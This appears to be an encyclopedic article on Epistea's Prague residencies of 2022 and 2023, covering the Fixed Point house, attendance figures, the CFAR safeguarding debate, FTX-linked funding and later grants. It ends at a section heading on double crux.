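# The Epistea Residency in Prague, 2022 and 2023

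## Epistea and the idea of a Prague season

The Epistea Residency brought people to Prague for about ten weeks in the autumn to work side by side in one house. Epistea, a Prague organisation for projects on clear thinking and on reducing catastrophic risks, ran two known rounds. The 2022 round, a pilot between September and November, took individuals from many fields, including AI safety. For the 2023 round, from 18 September to 25 November, Epistea (2023) instead invited applications from small teams with projects on rationality. Both rounds formed the core of a wider programme, the Prague Fall Season, which also included workshops, meetups and many visitors, who might come for only a single event.

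Epistea addressed its invitations to two overlapping communities, effective altruism (EA) and the rationality community. EA is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The rationality community is interested in "epistemics", meaning how people and groups form beliefs and how they could do it better, and in applied rationality, meaning techniques meant to improve a person's thinking and decisions in practice. The best-known teacher of these techniques is the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a US nonprofit that teaches them in retreats of four and a half days. CFAR took some techniques from academic literature, adapted others from outside practices, and devised several of its own, including double crux, in which two people who disagree look for a further claim that would change both their minds.

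### From a summer workshop to an umbrella organisation

According to Epistea's *Announcing a new organization*, a short history and staff list from May 2023, Jan Kulveit and a small group of collaborators founded Epistea in 2019 for research and education in rationality. That summer they ran the Epistea Summer Experiment, a six-day workshop in Prague on group rationality, or how people can think and decide well together. The organisers considered this subject far less developed than the study of how one person can think clearly.

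The organisers saw a central difficulty in the fact that people use beliefs both to track what is true and to coordinate with one another. Someone who gives up every convenient half-truth may therefore lose some of what holds groups together. The organisers did not know how large this loss was or what to do about it, and they thought even less was known about teaching the relevant skills.

The organisers used experiential education, a Czech tradition about forty years old in which learners go through a situation instead of hearing about it in a classroom. Participants played one game about using up a shared resource and another in which teams solved problems while one or two members secretly sabotaged the work. There were also outdoor games, a campfire ritual and a few ordinary classes. One class introduced the Internal Communication Framework, the team's own technique for settling a person's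 internal conflicts by treating the mind as if it contained several agents. Because so much of this was untried, the organisers invited only people with experience in applied rationality, many of them from CFAR workshops, and warned them that the content was experimental. They worried, among other things, about unsettling participants prone to mental health problems.

The organisers judged the workshop a success. In a survey on the last day, half the participants rated two of the coordination games extremely useful, and on average people felt able to ask about eight more people for help than before. The organisers acknowledged that the sample was small. Such a survey is also better at measuring enthusiasm than learning, and they planned a later one to check what participants had retained. They said they had made mistakes, including overestimating participants' stamina, preparing some activities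 at the last minute, and scheduling the event back to back with a summer school on AI.

Attendees' comments suggest that the contacts may have mattered more than the curriculum. One later wrote that the most important result was close friendships with a collaborator and a co-founder. When Epistea announced its next workshop, another commented that they had greatly enjoyed the experiment but doubted that any rationality workshop did much for work inspired by EA.

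That next workshop never took place. *Epistea Workshop Series* (nora, 2020), written on behalf of the team, had invited applications for a workshop near Oxford in May 2020, the first of three in Europe. It was to last three and a half days and cost £400. The pandemic stopped the series, and most of the original staff moved on to other projects.

In 2022 Irena Kotíková was looking for a fiscal sponsor, an existing organisation that could receive and manage money for her upcoming projects. Kotíková, who posts on the EA Forum as IrenaK, had chaired the Czech EA association and worked as a career coach. She and Kulveit decided to rebuild Epistea, under her leadership, as an umbrella body for projects on epistemics and "existential security", its term for reducing risks that could destroy humanity or its future. Epistea links the two subjects because it believes good action on such risks often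 depends on good thinking about them. By May 2023 Kotíková led four full-time staff and four contractors. Epistea had no institutional funding and relied on project-specific funding and overhead fees.

### Why a season, and why Prague

The immediate model for the season was EAGxPrague, a weekend conference for the EA community that Kotíková's team had run in May 2022 and about 410 people had attended. The organisers thought it a shame that everyone was in town so briefly, and on the website of the Prague Fall Season (2022) they explained their decision to "turn a weekend into 12 weeks".

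They start from the idea that people with related interests meet more often when many of them are in one place, and that some of these meetings lead to joint work. Large EA conferences in London and San Francisco already have this effect without anyone planning it, since people arrive at the same time and others arrange further events around the date. But the effect fades within days. Someone who stays on after a conference has little reason to expect company and may not have a desk to work at.

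A season is meant to solve both problems. The organisers choose a city and a period, announce them in advance and provide an office. Anyone considering a visit can then expect to find others there. The organisers described the autumn's events as a "Schelling point", a game theory term for an option that people choose without negotiating because each expects the others to choose it.

Another argument for a season was that people could join for a few weeks or months and then return to wherever they preferred to live, without moving house as they would to join a permanent hub. The organisers hoped that other places would hold seasons at other times of the year, perhaps the San Francisco Bay Area in winter, so that people who already travelled often could make fewer, longer trips. They credited the original idea to Elizabeth Garrett, one of their advisers, who had applied it to individual lives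 as well as to communities.

A drawback of this design is that people who arrive from many countries for ten weeks have no shared norms to fall back on. *A New Model for Global Community Building*, a set of notes on a talk that Kotíková gave at a Berlin conference in 2023, includes her comparison with ordinary local groups, which develop such norms because they meet all year and grow slowly around a stable core. The organisers also presented no evidence that a ten-week stay produces more than a weekend followed by some video calls. The claim is plausible, but in 2022 it was a hypothesis, and the organisers were right to call that year's season a pilot.

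According to the same notes, they conceived the season after the May conference and opened it in September. Their motives included Prague's popularity as a location and a wish for an alternative to the Bay Area and Oxford that people from mainland Europe could reach more easily. They also saw a prospect of funding, and Kotíková mentioned the FTX Foundation, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, during the first season. In March, before the conference, Kulveit had already told readers of the EA Forum to expect a significant new effort in Prague.

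He made that remark in a comment on the post *Where would we set up the next EA hubs* (Marius, Yannick and colleagues, 2022), which compared some two dozen possible locations on criteria such as local culture, visas, time zone and closeness to government. Kulveit called Prague "pareto-optimal", meaning that no other city would do better on one of his criteria without doing worse on another. His criteria were an existing community, quality of life, the cost of moving, a European location and what he called cultural sanity. With five criteria, many cities could meet this test, so the claim is weaker than it sounds. The post's short entry on Prague referred readers to Kulveit's comment for the case, so it is not independent support.

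The season's organisers made a similar case in more detail. Prague had about 20 people working full time in or with organisations they considered high-impact, and about a hundred in the wider EA and rationality communities. Living there was cheaper than in London or San Francisco. EU citizens could work freely, and citizens of many other countries could stay for three months without a visa. The organisers also thought the city was calmer than the main hubs, and recommended it to people who were distracted from useful work by competition for attention. They conceded that someone who felt too settled might do better in California.

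Events gave people a further reason to come that autumn. Kingsley (2025), in *2022 Czech Workshops*, recalls that CFAR held four workshops in Czechia during the season, its first mainline workshops since the pandemic lockdowns, with Kotíková as one of the two organisers. Several commenters under CFAR's invitation objected to the partnership, arguing that CFAR should not run residential retreats because of its past safeguarding failures, including at a programme for minors. A commenter speaking for CFAR replied that it had stopped running programmes for minors. Kotíková answered that her team knew the record well and would reduce the risks as far as it reasonably could, and that adults could decide for themselves whether to trust it.

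The season format was still in use near Prague in 2026. Hostačov's *A month of living, working, and thinking together* invites people to a "Spring Season" that March and April at a château about 70 minutes from the city, with 15 to 25 people living and working there at any time. Kotíková led the project that acquired the château in 2022.

### Fixed Point

The Czech community had used a room in a Prague teahouse, the Dharmasala, since about 2016. The room was too small for a season, so the organisers opened a house called Fixed Point in Vinohrady, a historic district near the centre, beside a large park. Epistea named the house after fixed-point theorems, mathematical results about when a function must leave some point unchanged, because they turn up in almost all the fields the house's users work in.

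The house has five floors and up to 50 workstations, most of them in small offices for one to eight people. A common room holds up to 60 people for events. There are also meeting rooms, call booths, two large kitchens, a dining area, a small gym, a nap room and a garden, and a guesthouse on the site sleeps up to ten. Much of this space is for eating and talking, which suits the idea of the season, since it depends on people running into each other between stretches of work.

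In 2022 subsidies paid for the desks. The following year Epistea began to move to paid membership, charging €880 a month for a desk, lunches and 24-hour access, with discounts for students and people on unstable incomes. It based the price on the monthly cost of running the house. One participant in the 2022 season, who had since worked from several other offices, said they had not been paid to praise Fixed Point and called it "by far, the best office space I've been to".

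### The debate about hubs

When the organisers announced the 2022 season on the EA Forum, the main objection concerned hubs in general. One commenter agreed that bringing talented people together was useful, but noted that funders were now paying for similar projects in Boston, Berlin, Cape Town and the Bahamas as well as Prague. If these projects mainly drew people from one another, the commenter argued, the money would achieve little, as when American states outbid one another for the same companies. The commenter doubted that things were so bad in practice, since a smaller hub probably drew on people nearby and those without a hub. They still asked whether anyone was coordinating the projects, and suggested that residencies should go first to people without a hub, other things being equal.

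In the fullest reply, a commenter disputed the premise that anyone was founding a hub, saying that Prague had had a coworking space since about 2017 and had about 15 people working full-time on relevant projects, but that the community there had neglected publicity. The commenter also argued that a single giant hub would be fragile, and not only in a physical catastrophe. If EA became a target in America's culture wars, for example, a movement concentrated in the United States would be harmed both by the hostility and by its own reactions to it. Two other commenters agreed that having hubs only in the US and the UK was a mistake.

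This answered part of the objection by giving a reason to want several hubs and showing that Prague was not starting from nothing, but it left open whether the projects were coordinating and whether people without a hub should have priority. An applicant to the residency provided better evidence on the worry about poaching. The applicant led a small group far from any hub, had no plan to move to Prague, and wanted to spend some time among other EAs before going home. To the extent that residents were like this applicant, the season did not permanently draw people away from other cities, though the money spent on it could still have gone to other hubs.

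The organisers had written that Prague's community was comparable to, or larger than, that of probably any other city in continental Europe. A commenter from Berlin reported that a quick headcount there had reached more than 30 people working full time on EA, compared with the organisers' own figure of about 20 for Prague. Nobody replied. In the March discussion under Marius and Yannick's post, Severin Seehrich had also put Berlin's whole community "somewhere in the 100s", while the Prague organisers counted about a hundred. These figures are rough and may not have been counted in the same way. They are consistent with Prague's community being comparable to Berlin's, but are some evidence against its being larger.

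A reader's question about what kinds of visa were available, and for which countries, also went unanswered. The organisers had written only that citizens of many non-EU countries could stay for three months without a visa, and that people who needed one could often get it.

### Programmes outside the residency

Epistea also supported several programmes outside the residency. They are easy to confuse with it because they shared a city, some staff and an interest in AI.

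PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, ran a research fellowship on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The first one lasted twelve weeks, from mid-June to early September 2022, and paired 20 scholars from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy with experienced alignment researchers. Fellows could work from a shared office in Prague, and one of their two retreats took place nearby. The fellowship had its own application process and stipend, and it ended as the Prague season was beginning.

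The Human Aligned AI Summer School is much shorter than the residency. Longterm Wiki's *Organizing the fifth Human-Aligned AI Summer School* records a grant to Epistea for a four-day event with 120 participants. The school is also older, since it ran back to back with the Summer Experiment in 2019. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group is a standing group with no seasonal intake. Epistea could support such bodies with administration, staff, infrastructure or fiscal sponsorship, but it started and ran the residency itself.

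## The 2022 residency: individuals from many fields

Kotíková's team had about four months, from May to September 2022, to prepare the first season. They knew the schedule was tight and that people tend to underestimate how long projects take, but they preferred to launch something imperfect and learn from it. The alternative, as Kotíková explained in the Berlin talk summarised in *A New Model for Global Community Building*, was to wait about a year and a half for a more polished start.

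### The call for applicants

The organisers called the programme the Prague Epistea Autumn Residency and accepted applications until 10 August. On the Prague Fall Season website, they recommended it to remote workers who wanted a change of scenery and people who needed inspiration for a new project or a big decision. They also invited anyone who wanted a long stay among others with similar interests.

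In the call, the organisers invited people from any field and did not ask them to form a team. They did not promise a mentor or require residents to finish anything by the end. This suited a remote worker with an established project, who mainly needed a desk and some company. It was riskier for someone deciding what to do next, who might have needed advice as well as time.

Residents could stay for up to three months between September and November. Epistea offered them a stipend, without stating the amount in the call, and reimbursement for travel, accommodation and other relocation costs. They would also get a desk at Fixed Point, access to local organisations and events such as the CFAR workshops, and a retreat near Prague with the other residents. Once the programme was running, it also included administrative help and coaching from Tee Barnett, who trains other coaches. People who missed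 the deadline could still apply to visit for up to two weeks, but the organisers advertised no stipend or travel money for visitors.

One reader of the announcement asked when applicants would hear back, since they would want to plan such a stay well in advance, but nobody answered in the thread. Anyone hoping to stay the full three months had about three weeks between the deadline and the start of September to receive a decision, find somewhere to live and perhaps arrange a visa. The timetable probably favoured people whose work was already flexible.

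### The residents

The 2022 residents worked on animal welfare, AI safety, forecasting, pandemic preparedness, community building, operations and communications, among other subjects. Some brought a specific project, while others were still exploring what to do. Epistea does not appear to have published a list of the residents or of what they produced, so it is unclear how many worked on AI safety or what that work involved.

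Mixing fields is reasonable if a season is meant to introduce people who would otherwise not have met, because specialists in one subject already meet at their own conferences. A forecaster and someone working on pandemics may also have more to offer each other than two forecasters do. But with such a mixture, fewer residents can follow the details of any one person's work or notice a mistake in it.

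Kotíková's experience suggests that this drawback was real. She named maintaining an intellectually stimulating environment as one of the pilot's three main challenges. It had been a central goal, but the organisers found it hard to achieve consistently for a varied group whose members kept arriving and leaving. She concluded that organisers have to work at it and cannot rely on the building to provide it.

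### How many people took part

Figures for the pilot come from three accounts, which do not fully agree. Epistea (2023) gave some when announcing the 2023 season. Epistea's *Announcing the Prague community space*, published the same day in May 2023, includes a figure for the house. Kotíková presented the most detailed figures in Berlin.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Long-term residents | Epistea, announcing the 2023 season |
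| 27 | Residents, with an average stay of about 9.2 weeks | *A New Model for Global Community Building* |
| About 150 | Visitors on long or short stays whom the team tracked | *A New Model for Global Community Building* |
| Over 300 | International visitors between September and December, in addition to residents | Epistea, announcing the 2023 season |
| 350 | People who visited the house during the season | Epistea, announcing the house |
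| About 357 | People who joined the season's workspace on Slack, a chat service | *A New Model for Global Community Building* |
| 55 to 60 | People in the house at the busiest time | *A New Model for Global Community Building* |
| Over 70 | Events, workshops and meetups that the team tracked | *A New Model for Global Community Building* |
| 137 | Participants in the four CFAR workshops, not counting 19 staff and instructors | *A New Model for Global Community Building* |

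The two counts of residents are close, and Epistea has not explained the difference. The visitor figures vary much more, partly because they measure different things. The figure of 357 counts members of a Slack workspace, which people could join without coming to Prague, so it does not measure attendance. The 350 people reported for the house may come from the same list, since the numbers are so close, and the number who visited could therefore be lower. The 150 tracked visitors are the safest minimum. People at the CFAR workshops may account for some of the gap between 150 and 300, but Epistea has not said whether its totals include them.

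Before the season, the organisers aimed to bring in an average of 30 to 60 additional people on longer stays, plus a few hundred short-term visitors. On the broadest counts, they reached the target for short-term visitors. The target for longer stays is harder to judge. Twenty-seven residents stayed for an average of 9.2 weeks, or about 248 weeks in total. If all of these stays fell within the 13 weeks from September to November, an average of about 19 residents were in Prague at any one time. Visitors on longer stays may have made up the difference, but the figure of 150 does not separate them from people who came for a few days.

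Occupancy rose after the opening, peaked at 55 to 60 people, and declined towards the end of the season in December. The peak figure may include people other than residents and visitors. It slightly exceeded the number of desks, but the building could hold 70 to 80 people if some worked on sofas.

In her talk, Kotíková defined community building as giving people opportunities to meet, to learn, and to create new connections and projects. The visitor and event figures relate to meeting and learning, but they do not include collaborations, papers or new organisations. When announcing the house, Epistea described it as a place where people made crucial career decisions and formed significant relationships, but gave no numbers or examples, which would have been useful evidence for the value of a long stay.

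The event total should also be read with care, because it counts an evening meetup and a workshop of several days as one event each. The programme included AI Safety Camp, in which teams try out research on AI safety, and a retreat for people building EA communities in Eastern Europe. It also included regular meetups, small discussion groups and social events.

### The CFAR workshops

Kotíková described the four CFAR workshops as a major draw. They had 137 participants in total, an average of about 34 each. When CFAR invited applications, it had planned the workshops for late September, October and two dates in November, the last still unconfirmed. They took place in a village about 90 minutes from Prague, so a participant could attend without ever working at Fixed Point.

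CFAR charged nothing, partly because the content was new and experimental and partly because it wanted participants to see themselves as collaborators instead of customers. The instructors kept many of the established techniques, including trigger-action plans and goal factoring. In a trigger-action plan, a person decides beforehand to respond to a particular cue with a particular action. In goal factoring, a person works out which goals an activity serves and whether something else would serve them better.

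Earlier workshops had concentrated on problems in participants' lives, which CFAR called "bugs". The main change in Prague was that the instructors planned to begin with what a person wanted and how they might move towards it. They also planned to cover the limits of improved productivity. This suited residents who had come to make a big decision, since techniques for working faster are of little use to someone who is unsure which project to choose.

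Kingsley, writing for CFAR three years later, called the workshops successful and said that both participants and staff had learned a lot. He also said the workshops had helped CFAR refine its later programmes and continue its public workshops after a long break. This is CFAR's view of its own work, and he included no survey results. The number of residents who attended is also unknown.

The dispute about CFAR's past safeguarding failures was about how much failure to tolerate, as well as whether the organisation had changed. One defender wrote that they still valued what they had learned at a workshop about five years earlier, and that CFAR had made bad mistakes but could still be useful to some people. The main critic had compared CFAR to a doctor whose errors were serious enough to end a career. The defender called this unfair, arguing that nobody would ban a film director or company founder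 who had several failures alongside some big successes. The critic replied that most jobs involving other people include a few duties, usually concerning safety, in which almost no failure is tolerable. For example, a teacher could keep their job after a bad lesson plan, but not after letting an assistant try to run off with a pupil.

The critic has the stronger argument, since a workshop's benefits to most participants do not show that it is safe for the rest. But the exchange concerns what past failures reveal about present risk. Another commenter, who had been asked to recommend possible participants, raised the more practical question of what safeguards were now in place, such as a code of conduct or a named person to deal with concerns. They pointed out that agreeing to attend an event with safeguards is very different from agreeing to attend one without them. Kotíková had said that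 adults could decide for themselves whether to trust the team, but adults need this kind of information to decide well. No one in the thread answered the commenter's question about safeguards.

### Funding and the collapse of FTX

Epistea's public accounts of the pilot do not identify who paid for the stipends, travel, housing and subsidised desks for about 25 people. No public source appears to show whether the FTX Foundation, which Kotíková had mentioned as a possible funder, gave money to the season or the residency, or whether FTX's bankruptcy affected either.

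The foundation did pay for Kotíková's other project, the château at Hostačov. *ESPR should return the FTX funded chateau*, an EA Forum post that drew on Czech press reports, put the grant at 107 million crowns, or about $4.5 million. The grant went to the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), a Czech non-profit that Kulveit chaired. The foundation paid it in July 2022, according to CryptoPotato's *Effective Altruism FTX-Linked Charity Org Spent $3.5 Million on Czech Castle*, which relayed reporting by Forbes.

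The critic on the EA Forum argued that ESPR should give the money back and that organisations in the movement should disclose purchases of this size. Kulveit answered that recipients had accepted their grants in good faith and could not have been expected to discover the fraud. He added that a Czech non-profit would probably break the law if it took a donation made for a specific purpose and sent it to a private company abroad. Kotíková said she knew of no legal way to get the money reliably to FTX's customers, and that ESPR would wait for the bankruptcy proceedings. She wrote that she had always intended to announce the purchase, but that the transaction had only just gone through.

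The critic replied that the team could have disclosed the purchase at any time since October. Kotíková also told Forbes that nobody had yet established the exact source of the money or whether the bankruptcy proceedings covered it. CryptoPotato noted that the body that issued the grant was not among the debtors in the case.

ESPR received this grant for the château, not for the residency. The château belonged to a separate legal entity, and neither that entity nor ESPR was Epistea. Epistea had no institutional funding in May 2023, but this does not show that it had lost money from FTX, since a new organisation can easily lack such funding for other reasons.

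### Feedback from residents and organisers

The residents' main criticism was that they wanted more and clearer guidance on what Epistea expected of them and what they could expect from the programme. Kotíková did not say how many felt this way, but the complaint is easy to understand. In the call for applicants, the organisers had invited people who did not yet know what they wanted to do, and had told them a good deal about desks and expenses but little about how they might spend their time.

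The organisers also criticised their own preparation. They had launched the season, the rebuilt Epistea and the house at the same time, and one of the three was always getting too little attention. Kotíková advised others to set up invoicing, reimbursements, policies and tracking systems before a programme begins, because these tasks seem secondary but cause delays later. Reimbursement mattered because Epistea had promised it to every resident. Weak tracking may also help to explain why the published figures are hard to reconcile.

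The lack of shared norms led Kotíková to recommend explicit rules on everything from cleaning to how people treat one another, along with policies for handling serious complaints. The organisers felt lucky to have avoided major problems and recognised they had not been fully prepared. Kotíková's remarks were about the whole season and are not evidence that the CFAR workshops lacked safeguards, but they strengthen the case for asking about such arrangements in advance, as the commenter had done, even when the organisers are experienced and mean well.

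Kotíková also said that running a community strains the organisers, because it requires constant contact with people and attention to their needs. To prevent burnout, she recommended breaks, time alone and a clear division of responsibilities. She still defended the decision to go ahead, arguing that people in EA and the rationality community tend to analyse plans at length and should not let uncertainty stop them from trying one. The pilot partly supports her argument, because it gave the organisers specific criticisms to act on before the 2023 round. But learning by trying depends on good records, and the hurried launch left little time to keep them.

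The public praise for the office quoted earlier, from a participant in the season, is much warmer than this feedback, but it is about the house and its surroundings, including the cheap restaurants and good cafés nearby. The participant does not claim to have been a resident and did not comment on the coaching or guidance that residents received. Someone could have enjoyed working at Fixed Point just as much and still have wondered what the residency expected of them.

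## The 2023 residency: teams working on rationality

Epistea set much more specific criteria for the 2023 round than for the pilot. Applicants needed a project on rationality or a related subject, and normally a team of three to five people. Each member had to commit at least 20 hours a week to the residency from 18 September to 25 November, which left room for a part-time job. Epistea expected each team to have produced something or reached a major milestone by the end.

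Epistea (2023) said in its July call for applications that it was offering this support in response to feedback from the pilot. It did not explain each change, but several correspond to problems in 2022. A goal and a mentor would give residents the clearer expectations that some had wanted in the pilot. The narrower subject also made residents more likely to understand one another's work well enough to criticise it.

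Twenty hours a week for ten weeks comes to 200 hours per person, so the smallest team would have at least 600 hours and the largest at least 1,000. That is roughly 15 to 25 weeks of full-time work by one person. It is enough to write a paper or build a prototype, but it leaves little time to invent a technique, teach it to people and check whether it helped.

When Epistea first described the programme in May, it wanted six to ten teams, which could have meant 18 to 50 people. By July it planned for 20 to 30 participants in four to ten teams, about as many people as in the pilot. People without a team could still apply, and Epistea would suggest other applicants for them to join. In exceptional cases it would accept someone working alone.

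Epistea had planned to settle admissions in early July, but extended the deadline to 24 July and promised replies by the beginning of August. That still left eight weeks between the deadline and the first day, compared with about three in 2022. Epistea also scheduled a live call to answer questions shortly before the deadline.

### The case for working on rationality

Epistea argued that work on new rationality methods had slowed significantly in recent years. On LessWrong, the rationality community's main forum, and among people interested in applied rationality, attention had moved to direct work on AI risk. Epistea thought clear thinking mattered as much as ever, because many of the problems that could arise as AI systems become powerful depend on how well people think, especially in groups. It hoped the residency would bring new people into the field.

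People in EA often argue for working in neglected fields, because the easiest useful projects may still be undone and one more person can then achieve more. But a field can also be small because people tried it and made little progress, and Epistea did not discuss this possibility in the call or give figures for the slowdown. CFAR's later description of itself as emerging from "about five years of hibernation" gives some support to the claim of a slowdown. But CFAR held its four Czech workshops during that time, and a pause in one organisation's teaching is weak evidence about research in the whole field.

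The link to AI is plausible but indirect. For a residency project to reduce AI risk this way, a team would have to develop a method that works, the people who make important decisions about AI would have to adopt it, and their decisions would have to improve as a result. Direct work on AI safety may involve fewer steps, although more people were already doing it. To justify its focus, Epistea needed to show only that a few dozen more people would do more good working on rationality than on AI safety, even if AI safety was more important overall, but it gave no estimate of this.

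Epistea described the residency as "somewhat similar" to PIBBSS and to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI alignment research with experienced mentors. Like them, it would offer mentoring and a fixed period of work. It would concentrate on epistemics and applied rationality, though projects could also contribute to alignment. MATS and PIBBSS mainly admit individuals, but Epistea wanted teams that could bring their own projects and keep other jobs.

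### Mentors and projects

Epistea named seven tentative mentors: Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR; Jan Kulveit; Nora Ammann, a co-founder of PIBBSS; Eli Tyre; Gavin Leech; Raymond Douglas; and Damon Sasi. Together they knew a great deal about earlier attempts to teach rationality. Some also had close ties to Epistea or to CFAR, a likely funder, so they were better placed to advise the teams than to judge them independently.

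Teams could propose their own projects, but Epistea listed six directions that it found exciting.

| Direction | An example Epistea gave |
|---|---|
| Theory of applied rationality | Rebuild the subject from scratch using geometric rationality and active inference |
| Group rationality | Design a way for groups to coordinate without relying on false beliefs |
| Practice of applied rationality | Find an easier way to pass on habits or techniques |
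| AI as an aid to human thinking | Build an automated assistant for double crux |
| Clearer thinking among the general public | Develop simple models that help people understand the transition to powerful AI |
| Resistance to "memetic hijacking", in which an ideology takes over someone's thinking | Make tools that help people avoid becoming "ideological bots" |

The first example combines geometric rationality with active inference. Geometric rationality compares uncertain options by their geometric average, which multiplies the possible outcomes together instead of adding them, as standard decision theory does. If a bet is equally likely to triple someone's savings or wipe them out, the ordinary average outcome is 1.5 times the savings, which makes the bet look attractive, but the geometric average is zero. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action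 as two ways for an agent to reduce the gap between what it predicts and what it senses.

The example for group rationality concerns the main difficulty of the 2019 workshop, that people also use beliefs to coordinate. In May, Epistea had also suggested further research on the Internal Communication Framework, a technique its team had taught in the summer of 2019. The residency was therefore partly a chance to resume work that the pandemic had interrupted.

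Epistea was also flexible about the kind of work. A team could do research, write explanations or course materials, make videos, develop a workshop or build software. Epistea described the need for a concrete product as a "soft boundary". The programme was therefore broad in a different way from the pilot. Everyone would be working on how people think, but a mathematician and a team making videos for the public might still have little useful advice for each other.

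### Support and funding

The practical support Epistea offered changed little between May and July. In both months it promised each team an office at Fixed Point, use of meeting rooms, daily lunches, help booking travel and accommodation, and mentoring by experts in the subject of the team's project. Epistea charged other users of the house €880 a month for a desk, so ten weeks would have cost about €2,000 per person.

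The July list omits two items that were on the May list: optional coaching by Tee Barnett and his trainees, and at least one retreat outside Prague. Both had been part of the pilot. Epistea did not say whether it had dropped them from the residency or only left them off the list. The July list includes access to the full programme of the Prague Fall Season. It also gives the mentors' names, which the May list did not.

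Funding was the larger uncertainty. In 2022 Epistea had offered residents a stipend and reimbursement of their relocation costs. In 2023 it said only that it might be able to fund travel, accommodation and salaries. CFAR had preliminarily committed to funding part of the programme, but teams would have to apply to CFAR separately for their projects. Epistea was waiting for other funders to decide and expected to know more by late July, so it encouraged people who could not come without funding to apply anyway. It was still looking for money for both its staff and the residents.

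Epistea also asked visitors to the season to help pay for running the house, and offered financial aid in some cases. These terms favoured people who had savings or could keep earning during their stay. The part-time minimum made it easier to keep a job, but a resident who worked half-time would have had less time for the project.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants mainly on behalf of the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, lists a $189,000 grant for Epistea's general support in its round for the second half of 2023. Epistea had lacked this kind of institutional funding in May. The grant could have helped pay for the residency, but the Fund's list does not link the two or show when the money arrived.

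### The dispute about measuring results

The most substantial discussion under the call was about how to tell whether the residency had worked. One commenter was excited about the programme but warned of a familiar failure in rationality training, in which people come to believe in methods nobody has tested against reality. The commenter wanted participants to show concretely how they were stronger afterwards, and that others who did the same training improved too.

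A second commenter agreed that the danger was real but thought that demanding quick, legible results could destroy much of value. They had become better at taking a moral stand while people yelled at them, and at thinking quickly when anxious. They considered these improvements measurable but could not attribute them to any one thing they had done. They thought they would have been much worse off if they had given up everything they could not justify within a few months, even though a good part of it was probably worthless.

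If some of the activities worked and others did not, a person who cannot tell which ones worked may reasonably keep them all. But a funder or an applicant choosing between programmes needs some reason to choose this one.

A third commenter was fairly confident that almost all the mentors understood the problem, and objected to aiming for measurable gains within about two months. In the commenter's experience, effective methods tend to raise the growth rate of something hard to measure, so that a person improves by, say, 80% a year instead of 15%.

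Some illustrative arithmetic shows what this reply gets right. Suppose that the ability in question could be measured, and that both rates compound steadily.

| Time since the start | Gain at 15% a year | Gain at 80% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks | About 3% | About 12% |
| One year | 15% | 80% |
| Three years | About 52% | About 483% |

After ten weeks the gap is only nine percentage points. Suppose Epistea had compared 25 residents with 25 similar people who stayed at home, and individual gains in each group typically varied by 20 points around the average. Chance alone would then often produce a difference of five or six points between the groups, so a test at the end of the residency could easily miss a true gap of nine, even though such an effect would be very valuable.

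But the effect would be easy to detect later, since in the same figures the gap grows from 65 points after one year to more than 400 after three. The third commenter's reply therefore supports measuring later rather than not measuring at all.

It also depends on the higher rate lasting. If residents improved by 80% in the first year and then returned to 15% a year, their total gain after three years would be about 138%, less than a third of the figure in the table. Enthusiasm often fades after an intensive programme, and a survey on the last day cannot show whether the higher rate will last.

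The first commenter, or someone taking the same side, replied that it was fair to propose a different signal, but asked whether there was one. Without one, they said, the programme would put off people who care about evidence. Nobody in the thread suggested a different signal. It is reassuring that the mentors know about the problem, but they could still make this common mistake.

Epistea's requirement for an output addressed only part of this concern. A finished tool or paper is easy to check, and outsiders can judge its quality. But a team could build a useful tool without its members thinking any more clearly, or learn a great deal from a project that failed. For projects that taught techniques, a better test would have been to ask participants and a comparison group a year later about particular decisions they had made. This test would have been imperfect, but it would have cost far less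 than the residency.

### Epistea after 2023

At least one team completed a project, since *Announcing the Double Crux Bot*, which introduces a chatbot, credits the residency. Epistea does not appear to have published how many teams came, so it is unclear how close it got to its target of 20 to 30 participants. There is no sign of a public call for another Epistea Residency after 2023. The 2026 Spring Season at Hostačov has a similar format but a different house and name.

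Epistea itself remained active. On its EA Forum profile, Epistea still calls itself an umbrella organisation and mentions Fixed Point and the Prague Fall Season, though this alone does not show that either was continuing.

The grants give a better picture of its recent work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists both the group each grant is for and the charity that receives the money. For the following groups, that charity was Epistea, except for one grant in 2026 that went to a body called Epistea US. The amounts exclude matching pledges, which the funder pays only if other donors contribute.

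| Round | Groups and recommended amounts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | PIBBSS, $186,000; Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, $58,000 | $244,000 |
| 2024 | AI Futures Project, $505,000; Sentinel, $131,000; Simplex, $74,000; Alignment of Complex Systems, $64,000 | $774,000 |
| 2025 | Alignment of Complex Systems, $400,000; Live Theory, $58,000; Amplifying AI Safety, $30,000 | $488,000 |
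| 2026 | Alignment of Complex Systems, $1,352,000; Simplex, $647,000; research led by Petr Salaba, $26,000; Groundless Alignment, $16,000 | $2,041,000 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) confirms the 2025 grants but gives higher totals for two of them, $706,000 for Alignment of Complex Systems and $128,000 for Live Theory, because it includes the pledges. It also says that some recommendations might never become final grants. These sums don't measure Epistea's own budget, since a fiscal sponsor passes most of the money on and usually keeps a fee. By 2025, the AI Futures Project and PIBBSS, under its newer name, Principles of Intelligence, received their grants directly instead of through a fiscal sponsor.

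Epistea also received money for the 2025 ILIAD conference on theoretical alignment research. Longterm Wiki's *Epistea — AI Safety Conference* reports two grants totalling $326,630 from Open Philanthropy, a large EA-aligned funder, while a list on Open Philanthropy's own website gives $200,000. The difference is probably due to a later addition, since the database dates the grant to March 2025 and notes that the amount changed that September. According to *Announcing ILIAD2* (2025), the conference was to bring more than 100 researchers to Berkeley, California, for five days, so it was not a continuation of the Prague season.

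Most of this money was for work on AI safety. In 2023 Epistea worried that attention was moving from rationality to AI risk, and the grants it handled afterwards fit that trend. The grants reflect what funders wanted to support as well as what Epistea wanted to do, and they do not show why Epistea stopped advertising the residency.

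## The Double Crux Bot and other projects from 2023

The Double Crux Bot, a chatbot that helped two people find out why they disagreed, is the only project from the 2023 residency with a public history from idea to end. Epistea had listed an automated assistant for double crux, a CFAR technique, among the projects it hoped to see. A reader of Sabien's essay *Double Crux*, which explains the technique, also asked whether anyone had built an interface for it. The reader thought the technique was unknown outside the rationality community mostly because it was hard to carry out.

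### How double crux works

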